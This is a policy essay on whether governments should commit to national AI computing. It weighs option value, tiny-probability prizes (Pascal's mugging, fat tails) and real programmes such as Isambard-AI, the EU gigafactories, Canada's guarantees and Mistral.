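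In the worked example, which option is best most often depends on how analysts try every possible set of odds. One approach is to let the chance of strong demand and the chance that latecomers are shut out vary independently from 0 to 100%. The small step is then best in 44% of cases, committing now in 31% and waiting in 26%. Another approach is to treat the three scenarios in the table alike and try every way of dividing 100% among them. Committing now is then best in 52% of cases and the small step in 37%. Although both approaches sound neutral, the second makes strong demand more likely on average because two of the three scenarios have it.

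A ministry can avoid this problem by reporting thresholds instead of counts. If the small step reliably holds the place, it beats building now whenever the chance of strong demand is below about 69%, regardless of how analysts sample the futures. Ministers can then debate whether the chance is that high, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure.

Dent and colleagues go further and regard Bayesian analysis as the only rational approach in principle, provided that analysts test it against different assumptions. They think the grid's possible futures are understood well enough to assign explicit probabilities, and would keep deep-uncertainty methods for messier problems. National AI spending seems messier than the grid, because people disagree about how to model the problem as well as about the odds. But when a ministry has three options for a single machine, testing a range of probabilities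 provides most of what a regret table does and also shows when the choice is close. Robust decision making becomes more useful when the ministry is choosing among many combinations of sites, chips, contracts and training programmes.

### Who has applied these methods to AI?

In 2025 and 2026, several researchers applied ideas from research on deep uncertainty to AI policy, mostly to safety and regulation. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators should be able to act early, adapt quickly and set risk limits suited to systems whose behaviour is hard to predict. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies robust decision making to the leading labs' safety policies. Those policies control what each company does with its own models, but they include little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would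 respond together if something went wrong.

Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each participant would file plans of the form "if this happens, we will do that". Participants might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their stated condition was met. A ministry could do the same for compute by publishing in advance the levels of demand at which it would build on its site or give it up.

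RAND, where Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed the method, has also worked on AI. Girven describes 52 runs of crisis exercises about artificial general intelligence, with policymakers, researchers and company leaders spending more than 1,400 player hours on nine scenarios. Such exercises are good for finding scenarios a ministry's list has missed, but they don't estimate what any choice is worth. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, urge the United States to avoid disaster and keep its long-term options open whatever course AI takes. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, wants resilience and risk management at the centre of national AI strategy.

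Clancy and Naugle's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) comes closest to the question of national compute. They map how electricity, water, chips, skilled workers and rival states affect a country's control over its AI. Their diagram could supply the uncertainties and relationships that robust decision making starts from, but it has no numbers yet, and they leave the simulation to later work.

None of these studies estimates the value of a national compute commitment. A government could do so using the grid operator's approach, which compares combinations of projects across several scenarios. It would first have to estimate what the computing capacity would be worth to its own researchers, hospitals and firms in each scenario, and publish those estimates so that doubters could try their own.

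## How does an asymmetric bet differ from a tiny chance of an enormous payoff?

Some advocates would object that a ministry's scenarios omit the most important one, in which AI transforms the world economy and a few countries collect most of the gain. They might grant that this outcome is very unlikely and still want it to settle the decision, because the gain would be so large. This argument rests on different assumptions from the asymmetric bet, although in both the government risks a small sum for the chance of a large one.

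### Three sources of asymmetry

A bet can look lopsided because the government can stop partway. For example, it can pay for a site now and wait to buy the chips until it knows more about demand. Such a bet can be worth making even if success is unlikely, but the government has to learn how the project is likely to turn out before it spends most of the money, and ministers have to cancel if the outlook is bad.

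A bet can also look lopsided because its possible gain is larger than its possible loss. A government that builds the whole machine today ends up either 14 ahead or 6 behind, so building it now is worthwhile only if the chance of strong demand is high enough.

In the advocates' new scenario, almost all the expected value comes from an outcome that almost certainly won't happen. So the government needs a probability it can defend, a reason to count vast gains in full, and evidence that early spending would win them. It can't check the probability against experience. A ministry that runs ten projects, each with a 40% chance of success, will soon learn whether 40% was roughly right. But if the chance is 0.1%, a government that makes one such commitment every two years needs almost 1,400 years for a 50% chance of at least one success.

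In the UK government's plan, Clifford argued mainly from the spread of possible outcomes. But he also hoped for influence over future AI's "values, safety and governance", a benefit with no obvious upper limit. An advocate who can't defend the odds may appeal to the size of that benefit instead, which changes the argument from an asymmetric bet to a tiny chance of an enormous payoff.

### Does a convex payoff remove the need to predict?

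Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, argues that having the right kind of payoff matters more than foresight. In *Understanding is a Poor Substitute for Convexity (Antifragility)*, Taleb (2012) explained technological discovery by convex payoffs, which gain more from a good surprise than they lose from an equally large bad one. One of his rules for research is that convexity is "easier to attain than knowledge". In *'Antifragility' as a mathematical idea*, a letter to *Nature*, he wrote that people can judge whether something is fragile by checking whether harm or benefit accelerates, without having to predict rare events.

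In the worked example, only a government that can still say no has a convex payoff. It collects the gain after good news and avoids the loss after bad news, without forecasting demand any better. Taleb's argument therefore supports trials, reservations and waiting, but not a full commitment today.

The odds still matter, because options cost money. The small early step beats doing nothing only if the chance of strong demand is above about 8%, compared with 30% for the full commitment. A ministry with a convex payoff can therefore work with a much rougher estimate of the odds.

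Taleb also denied that trial and error always works, since some errors make planes crash and buildings collapse. It works only when failures stay small. If ministers respond to bad news with rescue money, and the contract adds exit charges, losses grow faster as the project gets worse. The payoff is then concave, so more uncertainty makes the project a worse bet.

### One chance in a thousand

Now suppose the capacity has a 0.1% chance of being worth 20,000, or £20 trillion, which is more than six years of UK output. The chance of weak demand falls from 60% to 59.9%, and everything else stays the same.

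| | Commit now | Wait two years | Small step that holds the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme outcome | 2.0 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Extreme outcome, open to latecomers | 22.0 | 23.3 | 22.3 |
| Extreme outcome, closed to latecomers | 22.0 | 5.1 | 22.3 |

The extreme outcome makes committing now eleven times as valuable, but waiting is still better if a machine built two years later would also win the prize. The prize would have to reach about 34,000 for the two-year delay alone to justify building now.

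If only early builders can win the extreme prize, waiting is worth 5.1 again and committing is far better. Committing now beats waiting as long as delay would forfeit more than about 7% of the extreme prize, compared with 35% of the ordinary prize in the base case. The extreme prize therefore affects the choice only if acting early changes how much of it a country can expect to win.

A vast prize also makes a small step look poor if the step is unreliable. The small step is slightly better than the full commitment if it is certain to hold the country's place. If it worked only half the time in the extreme case, it would be worth 13.2. It would have to work about 98.5% of the time to match the full commitment.

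The decision depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the chance of the extreme outcome is 0.01% instead of 0.1%, committing is worth 4.0 and waiting 5.1, so the government should wait, even though waiting gives up any chance of the extreme payoff. Committing is the better choice only if the chance is above about one in 6,500. An adviser who says "one in a thousand" and another who says "one in ten thousand" may have the same vague sense that the outcome is very unlikely, but their numbers lead to opposite decisions.

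### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) uses a short dialogue to show how multiplying tiny probabilities by huge prizes can lead to absurd choices. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had coined the name two years earlier.

A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with ten times its value. Pascal puts the chance that he will keep his word at one in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the value instead. Pascal finds the larger promise much less believable. The mugger then claims magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he will deliver whatever he promises at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for a wallet worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

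Pascal's reply to the second offer was sound, because a bigger promise is usually less likely to be kept. He lost the argument when he accepted the same probability for promises of any size. A minister can give the same reply to an advocate who raises the claimed value of a national AI stake from £20 trillion to £200 trillion without new evidence.

Another reply, from Hiller and Hasan's *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023), is that Pascal may dismiss the mugger's tiny chance if other choices carry similar chances of similar rewards that nobody mentioned. The £10 billion could also pay for fusion research or vaccines against future pandemics, and each has some small chance of an enormous benefit. An advocate of spending it on AI has to show that AI's chance is larger than the chances from these alternatives.

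*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a new mugger who claims no magic powers. In a pub, this mugger asks for a pint of beer, appealing to the tiny but realistic chance that everyday actions affect humanity's long-term future. National AI spending is closer to this version, because AI could transform an economy and the doubt is about how much difference one purchase makes.

#### Refusing tiny chances

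The simplest defence is to treat very small probabilities as zero however much is at stake, which Bradley Monton recommends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He argues that people who always follow expected value will sometimes make choices that will very probably leave them poor for no good reason.

A rule like this needs a threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, which would mean the government still counts the 0.1% outcome. But the result also depends on how people describe the outcomes. If an official splits the extreme outcome into twenty equally likely ways that AI could transform the economy, each has a 0.005% chance, and the government would ignore them all.

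*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a better version of the rule that tiny probabilities should be ignored. This version considers the probability of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one. It largely ignores the very best and very worst results, using them only to break ties. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (Cibinel, 2023) argues that any precise procedure of this kind either lets back in the gambles it was meant to rule out or leads to circular preferences.

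*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) takes the opposite side. It defends "fanaticism", the view that for any probability above zero and any guaranteed benefit, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. For example, a donor might have to choose between spending $2,000 on bed nets that will certainly save one life and spending it on physics research with a minuscule chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the distant future. Wilkinson grants that fanaticism is counterintuitive but thinks that rejecting it is worse.

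One of Wilkinson's arguments starts from uncertainty about how much value past civilisations contained. For someone who judges acts by the total value in the world, adding that uncertainty to both options can make the gamble better, in that it has at least as high a chance as the safe option of reaching any given level of total value. So a person who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the gamble because of doubts about what happened in the ancient Indus Valley, which no choice today can affect. Suppose years of archaeology could resolve those doubts. This person already knows that, whatever they dug up, they would then find the gamble no better than the safe option, yet they must prefer the gamble until they dig.

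Beckstead and Thomas show how hard it is to find a comfortable position between these views. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for a vast number of years and will otherwise die that night. A theory must therefore accept the final gamble (recklessness), reject one of the trades however large the offer (timidity), or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas find both recklessness and timidity hard to believe, and don't claim to have solved the problem.

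These puzzles matter less for a 0.1% chance than for the mugger's one in 10 quadrillion. Governments often spend money on one-in-a-thousand risks. The Thames Barrier's designers, for example, aimed to protect London against a flood with about that chance of happening in any year. But they had long records of tides, and nobody has comparable records of national AI programmes. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes well-established low probabilities from those that mainly reflect ignorance about how the world works, and defends ignoring the second kind. That seems a better guide for a ministry than a fixed threshold, although the ministry would still have to decide how much ignorance is too much.

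### When expected losses have no limit

Economists faced a similar problem with climate change, where the extreme outcome is a disaster. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved what he called a "dismal theorem". The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Nobody knows how strongly the climate amplifies emissions, and a finite number of studies can't settle it, because extreme warming lies outside anything people have observed.
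2. This leaves the probabilities with a "fat tail". As outcomes become more extreme, their probability falls much more slowly than it would under an ordinary bell curve.
3. Meanwhile, each unit of consumption that people lose hurts more than the one before. As disasters grow, this harm rises faster than their probability falls.
4. The amount that people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of future consumption therefore has no upper limit.

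Weitzman illustrated the tail with a 5% chance that warming would eventually exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C, though he stressed that these guesses were extremely crude. He also explained why cutting off the tail doesn't help. Setting a minimum level of consumption makes the answer finite, but the answer can depend heavily on the minimum chosen. If society values its own survival at 100 times a year's consumption, the minimum is about 1% of today's level. At 1,000 times, it is 0.1%, and nobody knows which figure is right.

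Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem holds only under two strong conditions. People's welfare must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be fat enough. In a simplified version, the probability of very low consumption c is proportional to c raised to the power k, so a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite whenever k is greater than a − 2, where a is the degree of risk aversion. With a risk aversion of 3.5, for example, it is finite if k is 2 and infinite if k is 1. Nordhaus published the argument the next year in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*.

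Nordhaus thought the condition on welfare was unrealistic, because it implies that society would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision. In practice, societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinous. He also found that the distribution of past collapses in consumption did not have a fat enough tail for the theorem to apply. Weitzman (2011) answered that he cared far more about the simple ideas behind his approach than about its technicalities.

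Nordhaus's point about policy matters most for AI. Weitzman's model doesn't include a decision. If the worst asteroids would destroy the Earth whatever anyone did, they would make the expected loss enormous but wouldn't affect the choice between defences. For the same reason, the 20,000 in the worked example isn't a reason to build early if latecomers can win it too.

The theorem also doesn't support chasing vast prizes. It assumes that each lost pound hurts more than the one before, which also means that each extra pound helps less. Weitzman suggested a risk aversion of 2. At that level, losing half of all consumption would hurt a country as much as infinite wealth would help it. Suppose the UK consumed everything it produced, about £3.1 trillion a year, and the £20 trillion prize arrived evenly over ten years. The prize would then count for only about £12 trillion, and no ten-year prize,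 however large, could count for more than £31 trillion. This limit protects a government from muggers who promise ever larger prizes at tiny odds, though Beckstead and Thomas would call it timid.

### Is the chance tiny in the case of AI?

The chance that AI transforms the economy is not tiny, so it is a mistake to dismiss the advocates' premise as a Pascal's mugging. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. These figures may be too low, because AI has improved quickly since then. Winter and Bullock's 2026 case for stronger regulators starts from a similar premise.

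But the bet depends on the chance that a particular commitment changes what the country gets. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI transforms the economy soon enough to matter, a 5% chance that a country's share would then depend on who built early, and a 10% chance that this £10 billion machine would then make the difference. The product is 0.1%, the figure in the worked example, and the government should build now. If the machine has only a 1% chance of making the difference, the product is 0.01%, and the government should wait.

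The three figures are only illustrations, but even if AI were certain to transform the economy, the final probability would rise only fivefold. Ministers should ask about the other two chances, which are much less certain and which advocates seldom estimate. A £10 billion machine costs about 7% of what Alphabet alone expects to invest this year, so it would have to do something that the large companies' spending doesn't, such as giving British researchers access that no company would sell them.

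### Extreme harms

Extreme outcomes also include disasters. In the 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

As with the prizes, a harm affects the decision only if the commitment makes it more or less likely. A disaster that would reach Britain from abroad whether or not the government commits is no reason to build or to wait. But a government could raise the danger by backing a lab that joins the race between developers, or by hosting a powerful model that criminals or a hostile state then steal. It could lower the danger if its machine supported research on AI safety.

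In the worked example, where only early builders can win the extreme prize, committing now is worth 22.0 and waiting is worth 5.1. If building early also added a 0.085% chance of losing 20,000, the two options would be worth the same. A smaller risk would cancel the advantage of building early if each lost pound hurts more than the one before. With a risk aversion of 2, and both the prize and the loss spread over ten years, an added risk of about 0.016%, or one in 6,200, would be enough.

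Nobody can estimate a one-in-6,200 risk of harm any better than a one-in-1,000 chance of a prize, so an advocate who counts the prize can't dismiss the harm as too speculative. Beckstead and Thomas's paradox also arises for bad outcomes, and they think their arguments against timidity are, if anything, stronger there. A government that lets a remote prize justify its spending has to weigh remote disasters in the same way, and it may then no longer know whether the extreme outcomes favour building at all.

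## Which kinds of AI commitment meet the conditions?

The same five conditions apply to every AI commitment: the loss is capped and affordable, the gain is large, moving early raises the country's share, the opportunity will not be available later at a similar price, and no cheaper step would keep it open. A supercomputer for universities, a subsidised data centre, shares in a lab and a contract for foreign models meet these conditions to very different degrees.

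### Computers for researchers and start-ups

Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource. The government announced it in September 2023 and paid £225 million for it. It opened in full in July 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA chips. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, each company that the Sovereign AI Unit supports can use up to a million hours of chip time. Fewer than 50 full grants would occupy the machine for a year. Start-ups applied for 67 million hours in three months, about 1.4 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year.

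The strongest part of this case is that the loss is capped. The machine cost about 2% of the £10 billion in the worked example. Spread over five years of continuous running, its cost is about 94p per chip-hour before electricity and staff, so a full grant uses roughly £1 million of public hardware. Renting the same chips from a cloud company is the obvious cheaper step, and a ministry can compare the rental price with these figures.

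The case is weakest on urgency, because a machine bought two years later would do more work for the same money. But waiting is valuable only if the government expects to learn something, and a queue for the existing machine is already good evidence of demand. In the worked example, building now beats waiting once the chance of strong demand passes about 83%. For another machine of similar size, the chance may well be that high. It is harder to be that confident about the twentyfold expansion the government plans by 2030, because current users pay nothing. If most of them left when charged even a fifth of the cost, the case for the larger programme would fail.

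Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, said of the start-up fund, "We believe in Britain and we are betting on Britain." The computing, at least, is hardly a bet. Keeping the gain in Britain is riskier, since a foreign company can buy a successful start-up after British taxpayers have paid to train its models.

### Data centres on a larger scale

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories, data centres with at least 100,000 advanced chips each. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) put the plan at about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors. Governments had committed only about €1 billion of their part. The EU had spoken of €20 billion for the gigafactories in early 2025, and Brookings points out that the public sum has since fallen.

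The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's supercomputing body, and several member states will commit public money in advance to buy computing time from AI gigafactories once they are built. EuroHPC hopes this guaranteed demand will persuade investors to build them. The Commission estimates that each site needs at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Agence Europe reported that France has promised to order €100 million of computing from a gigafactory on French soil, about 2% of the cost of one site.

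The EU's schedule for AI gigafactories has already slipped. Tenders were due on 12 November, but on 22 October Brussels moved the date to 3 December because nobody had bid, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids proves little, since bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The second delay is more significant. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) records that on 5 November the organisers moved the deadline for one of the two lots to 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their national budget procedures. The Commission had hoped to have sites running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). That lot's deadline is now twelve weeks later than first planned,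 so autumn 2028 looks more likely.

Most of the public money is also meant to come from the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and needs every member state's agreement. Investors are therefore waiting for a customer whose budget isn't settled.

Governments pay for time on working machines, so their loss has a clear limit. It is much less clear that the order would raise Europe's share of the gain. The chips will be American, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure them, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Nandlall notes that the rules require European-led consortia even though the hardware is imported, so Europe gets legal control of the building, but the profits may go elsewhere.

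The order could also pay for capacity that investors would have built anyway. If that is true of half of the €30 billion, €10 billion of public money brings only €15 billion of new capacity, and the public cost of each new euro doubles from 33 to 67 cents. This is why the Carnegie researchers advise against subsidizing profitable projects with scarce public funds. A subsidy makes sense only within a fairly narrow range of private demand, because the site may stand half empty if customers stay away and doesn't need the money if they are queuing. The case for the gigafactories would be much stronger if companies signed binding orders that took effect only once the public order was in place.

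#### Canada's guarantees

Canada's 2026 budget, published in November, promises to help Canadian AI companies obtain 500 megawatts of computing. Canada now has about 300 megawatts. *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026) explains that the government intends to use backstops, which are promises to pay if a customer can't, and offtake agreements, which are contracts to buy output in advance. The government hasn't settled the details.

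Sean Mullin, a former economic adviser to the prime minister, describes the problem the guarantees should solve. Data centre builders need large, reliable customers before a bank will lend to them, and they can choose between a rich foreign company and a young Canadian one. "Almost nobody has capacity available at any price," says Ali Asaria of the start-up Transformer Lab. Canada's strongest claim is therefore that the opportunity is disappearing now. But if builders already have more customers than they can serve, a guarantee mostly changes who gets the machines rather than increasing the country's total capacity. That may still be a good aim.

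A guarantee also reverses the asymmetry. Suppose a private firm would build the machine in the worked example and collect all its value. Building now is worth 2.0 to the firm and waiting is worth 5.1, so it waits. To make it build now, the government has to promise to cover about 5.2 of the 6 that the firm would lose if demand proved weak. That promise costs 3.1 on average, which equals the option value the firm gives up by building now. The government pays if demand is weak but gets no share of the 14 that the firm gains if demand is strong. The promise is worth making only if having the machine two years earlier brings the country at least 3.1 in benefits that the firm can't charge for.

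The cap on the loss is the weakest part of the Canadian plan until ministers publish the terms. At the rents in the Carnegie model, 500 megawatts would bring in about US$1 billion a month at full capacity. Guaranteeing a single year's rent could therefore expose the government to a loss of up to US$12 billion, though it could reduce the loss by renting the machines to someone else. Customers are most likely to default when AI disappoints, which is also when new customers are hardest to find. A dollar limit on losses, a short guarantee and a requirement that builders bear the first part of any loss would make this a much better bet.

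#### The Gulf

The United Arab Emirates comes closest to meeting the conditions at large scale. Chatham House reports that the country has committed to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure and will host a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, the first foreign site of OpenAI's Stargate project. The builders planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. Saudi Arabia is following a similar course through Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund, and Chinese companies such as Huawei are also active there.

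Leicht argues in *Datacenter Delusions* (2025) that the Emirates are the one plausible candidate for an "AI oil state", a country that sells computing to others as Qatar sells gas. Leicht suggests that a major oil power has about 5% of world oil supply, and projects that the Emirates could reach 5–10% of world computing. On the same projections, the EU's gigafactories and France's own plans would together reach about 2%.

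The Emirates can afford the loss, have cheap energy and can build quickly, but their bet depends on Washington. According to *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, a Tony Blair Institute paper by Song, Tsukioka and colleagues (2026), the Emirates get American computing in return for accepting export controls and limits on working with China. If Washington refused to license the next generation of chips, they would be left with expensive data centres full of ageing machines. Further attacks like the drone strikes of March 2026 could also drive customers away.

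### Shares in a national lab

France and Canada each support a leading domestic lab. Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, has invested in Mistral, including in a September 2025 funding round that valued the company at €11.7 billion. In December 2024, Canada committed up to C$240 million to Cohere to pay for computing rather than shares. According to Brookings, by September 2026 Mistral was still developing models, but it was also selling computing capacity, hosting other companies' models, and relying more on NVIDIA's hardware and Microsoft's money and customers.

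A government that waits two years for good news can still build the machine in the worked example for about 10, but it can't buy shares at the old price, because the market will already have raised it. So the claim that the chance won't be there later at a similar price is stronger for shares than for data centres or almost anything else a government buys.

The same market makes the bet less attractive than it looks. A government that invested €1 billion at Mistral's 2025 valuation would own about 8.5% of the company. If Mistral grew to be worth €300 billion, the stake would be worth about €26 billion, so a 4% chance of that growth would be enough to break even on average. But private investors can do this calculation too, and they set the price. A government earns more than an ordinary return only if it knows something they don't, or if the country gains in ways that shareholders can't.

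A small stake is unlikely to raise the country's share of those wider gains. Mistral raised €1.3 billion in 2025 from the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML alone, so it probably didn't depend on the French state to survive. A minority shareholder also doesn't decide where a company puts its researchers or whom it sells to.

Chatham House now regards Google's 2014 purchase of the London lab DeepMind, for more than $500 million, as a major strategic loss for the UK. It proposes using the power to block such sales, which costs far less than buying shares. Britain has had that power since 2022. Blocking a sale doesn't fully solve the problem, because the lab still needs funding. An independent DeepMind might never have had the computing power that Google gave it.

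Public shares would be easier to defend if they came with rights that ordinary investors don't get, such as a veto over a foreign takeover or guaranteed access to the models in a crisis. Without such rights, a ministry has only a very risky financial investment in a single company.

### A frontier lab built by a coalition

The largest commitment anyone has costed in detail is Leicht's proposal for a publicly funded lab that could match the leading American labs. Leicht expects the EU, Canada and Australia to be the most likely founders, and would welcome Britain, Japan and South Korea later. The cost figures are guesses, and Leicht is confident only about their order of magnitude.

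| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips in secure data centres, drawing 5–6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep voters and regions on side, such as energy subsidies and AI dividends | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the countries' existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Rented computing until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity, grid improvements and power stations | $13 billion |
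| Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| Total | about $500 billion |

The staff budget would include $2.5 billion for about seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 technical staff, and at least $10 billion to replace the shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving American labs. Leicht calls the $80 billion for political support "effectively a package of bribes" but notes that Europe spent hundreds of billions on Covid and energy prices.

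The EU's seven gigafactories would have about 700,000 chips in total, less than a quarter as many as this project, spread over separate sites and shared with many other users. Newer chips would narrow the gap, but the gigafactories can't be a cheap version of this project.

The founders could afford the lab, which at $125 billion a year would cost about half a per cent of their combined output. But the loss has no cap. Leicht expects a model to stay at the frontier for only about three months, so the lab would need more money to keep its place, and governments would have to subsidise its products at first. Leicht also wants members to commit most of their money in a form they can't withdraw, because the United States would try to persuade them one by one to leave.

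A coalition that makes it impossible for members to leave also makes its project very hard to stop, which raises the payoff needed to break even. Suppose the project has a 20% chance of success and nothing is recoverable if it fails. If members commit the whole $500 billion at the start, success must be worth $2.5 trillion for them to break even. A first stage that paid only for the founders, senior researchers, rented computing and coding agents would cost about $40 billion. If that stage showed whether the project would work, members would spend the remaining $460 billion only if it would. The expected cost would fall to 40 + 0.2 × 460 = $132 billion, and the break-even value of success to $660 billion. In practice a first stage would give a much less certain answer, so the savings would be smaller.

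The claim that no cheaper step would do is the strongest part of the argument if access to the leading models really closes, because a smaller lab would then be left behind. A long American cut-off that covered allies and every leading developer would therefore do most to change the verdict. But the US government would also have to keep allowing chip sales to the project. Leicht hopes that NVIDIA would lobby for the sales, and that the coalition could threaten to withhold chip-making machines and materials if they stopped. That threat would use up most of these countries' bargaining power on a single project.

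Leicht doesn't recommend starting now. The essay describes access deals with American firms as a decently hedged bet for the present, and sets out the full cost of reaching the frontier partly to show how unlikely that alternative is. Being open about the cost makes the essay more useful than most national strategies, which seldom include it.

### Buying and adapting models

Most governments could use AI without owning a lab. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of options for governments that want a large language model (LLM). They can pay for each use of a company's model, rent a private copy, connect a purchased model to their own records, adapt an existing model with local data, or train one from scratch. Control and cost both increase along this range. The paper compares the options on seven criteria, including security, cost, local language and talent,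 and doesn't recommend a single option for every country.

Several of them helped to build national models, so their experience is useful. Singapore's SEA-LION project began in late 2022 by training small models from scratch, mainly to teach its staff how, but also because the best open model at the time barred commercial use. Once better open models appeared with looser licences, the team switched to adapting them with data in languages such as Khmer, Burmese and Lao. The third version had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but the fourth had 27 billion because users in the region wanted something cheaper to run.

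Adapting the 70-billion-parameter model took about 76,000 hours of chip time. Switzerland needed about 6 million hours for the main training run of Apertus, a model of the same size that it built from scratch. The chips weren't identical, but adaptation took roughly one-eightieth of the computing. The Swiss team had other aims, including full openness and respect for data owners, and the arrival of a new national supercomputer with about 11,000 chips prompted the project. Christoph accepts that such a model can help to set standards but thinks it belongs in the research budget, since a country can't bargain with something it gives away.

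Building can also go wrong on a small scale. Lu and colleagues cite a legal chatbot that New York City built for more than $600,000 and shut down after it gave unreliable advice.

Renting and adapting easily meet the capped-loss condition, because the government can stop when a contract ends. They do least to raise the country's share of the gain, since the fees mostly go to foreign suppliers. Suppliers often replace a model within months, so the buyer needs a contract that lets it keep the old version running while it tests the new one. Christoph recommends contracts with several suppliers, training places for the government's own engineers, and source code held by a third party. Leaving a supplier this way costs a fraction of building at home, but only if officials have already tried moving their work from one supplier to another.

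Lu and colleagues give one good reason not to rely on buying alone, which they call "capability debt". A country that never trains or adapts anything falls behind in skills that money can't quickly replace, even as the price of computing falls. They recommend modest early spending on pilots, national tests for models and small prototypes, along with agreed events that would reopen the decision, such as a supplier's price rise or a large improvement in open models. Combining these measures with buying would look inadequate if an American order cut off every leading supplier while open models were far behind them. Until then, advocates of the other commitments have to show what those would add.

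### The case for building and the case against

Those who favour national capacity think dependence gets harder to escape every year. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, told the European Parliament in 2025 that "a European AI is essential for our future independence". The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) called the gigafactories "critical infrastructure for Europe's industrial sovereignty and future competitiveness". The Forum represents more than 3,000 AI companies that would be able to use the gigafactories, so it has an interest in the case for them.

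According to Brookings, dependence grows as foreign platforms spread into factories and hospitals, because data builds up inside their systems, workers learn their tools, and officials become reluctant to disrupt services that people rely on. If this is right, waiting increases dependence in a way that chip prices don't reflect. It would also be a reason to act soon on procurement rules and portable data, before deciding about data centres, which cost much more.

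Leicht's *Datacenter Delusions* makes the best argument on the other side. A country might want domestic computing for one of four purposes: running a few sensitive services, running all its AI, training specialised models, or training frontier models. Each purpose needs different types and numbers of chips and a different level of security. A secure site for military systems is poorly suited to running cheap chatbots, and a frontier lab needs far more computing than either. Many governments were planning for 100,000 to 500,000 chips (in NVIDIA H100 equivalents) without saying which purpose they would serve. Leicht calls a data centre without such a plan "at best a highly costly contingency, at worst a disastrous investment".

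This weakens the common defence that general-purpose capacity keeps every choice open. It can keep some open, since many chips can both train and run models, but a ministry that can't name the first users can't know how much capacity it needs or whether it has bought the right kind. Leicht's objection is least persuasive for machines like Isambard-AI, which already have users waiting.

The published strategies for middle powers mostly favour selective building. Song and colleagues prioritise secure access to the best foreign models. They also recommend some domestic computing for health care, national security and other critical services, though they think advocates of self-sufficiency often exaggerate this need. Their institute's biggest donor has been Larry Ellison, co-founder of Oracle, which sells cloud computing, so their preference for foreign suppliers deserves the same scrutiny as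 NVIDIA's preference for national ownership.

Brookings recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea pool efforts that need scale and concentrate on AI for physical industries, where American platforms are less established. Its most practical proposal is binding public procurement. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so 0.5% of one year's purchases would equal the entire public contribution to the gigafactories. A hospital that has to buy software anyway risks only the difference between a European product and the one it would otherwise have chosen. This is a far smaller bet than building a data centre, but it becomes expensive if officials keep buying a worse product for years.

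### How the answer changes from country to country

Chatham House describes four strategies and the countries each one suits. A country can specialise in something others need, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines. It can align with one superpower, as the Emirates have done, or share costs with neighbours, as EU members do. Or it can hedge by combining several foreign suppliers with a few national strengths, which suits Singapore and Japan because they have the expertise to manage a complicated system.

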